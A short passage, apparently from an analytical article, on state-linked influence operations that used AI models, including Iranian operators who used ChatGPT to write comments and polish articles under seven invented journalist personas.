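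Unlike text, the center's local staff could do original research and deal with people who would have ignored an anonymous account. The operators' reports to their superior may exaggerate the results, but the official denials show that someone outside the operation noticed. The operators may also have used another company's model to write campaign material.

A domestic party could hire a friendly research institute more easily than a foreign government could set one up in secret. It would still have to pay the institute's staff, whatever an LLM cost. OpenAI wrote that this operation and an Iranian one "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier.

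The Iranian operators tried both approaches. They used ChatGPT to generate batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. They also used it to polish articles and pitches from seven invented journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. One of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers.
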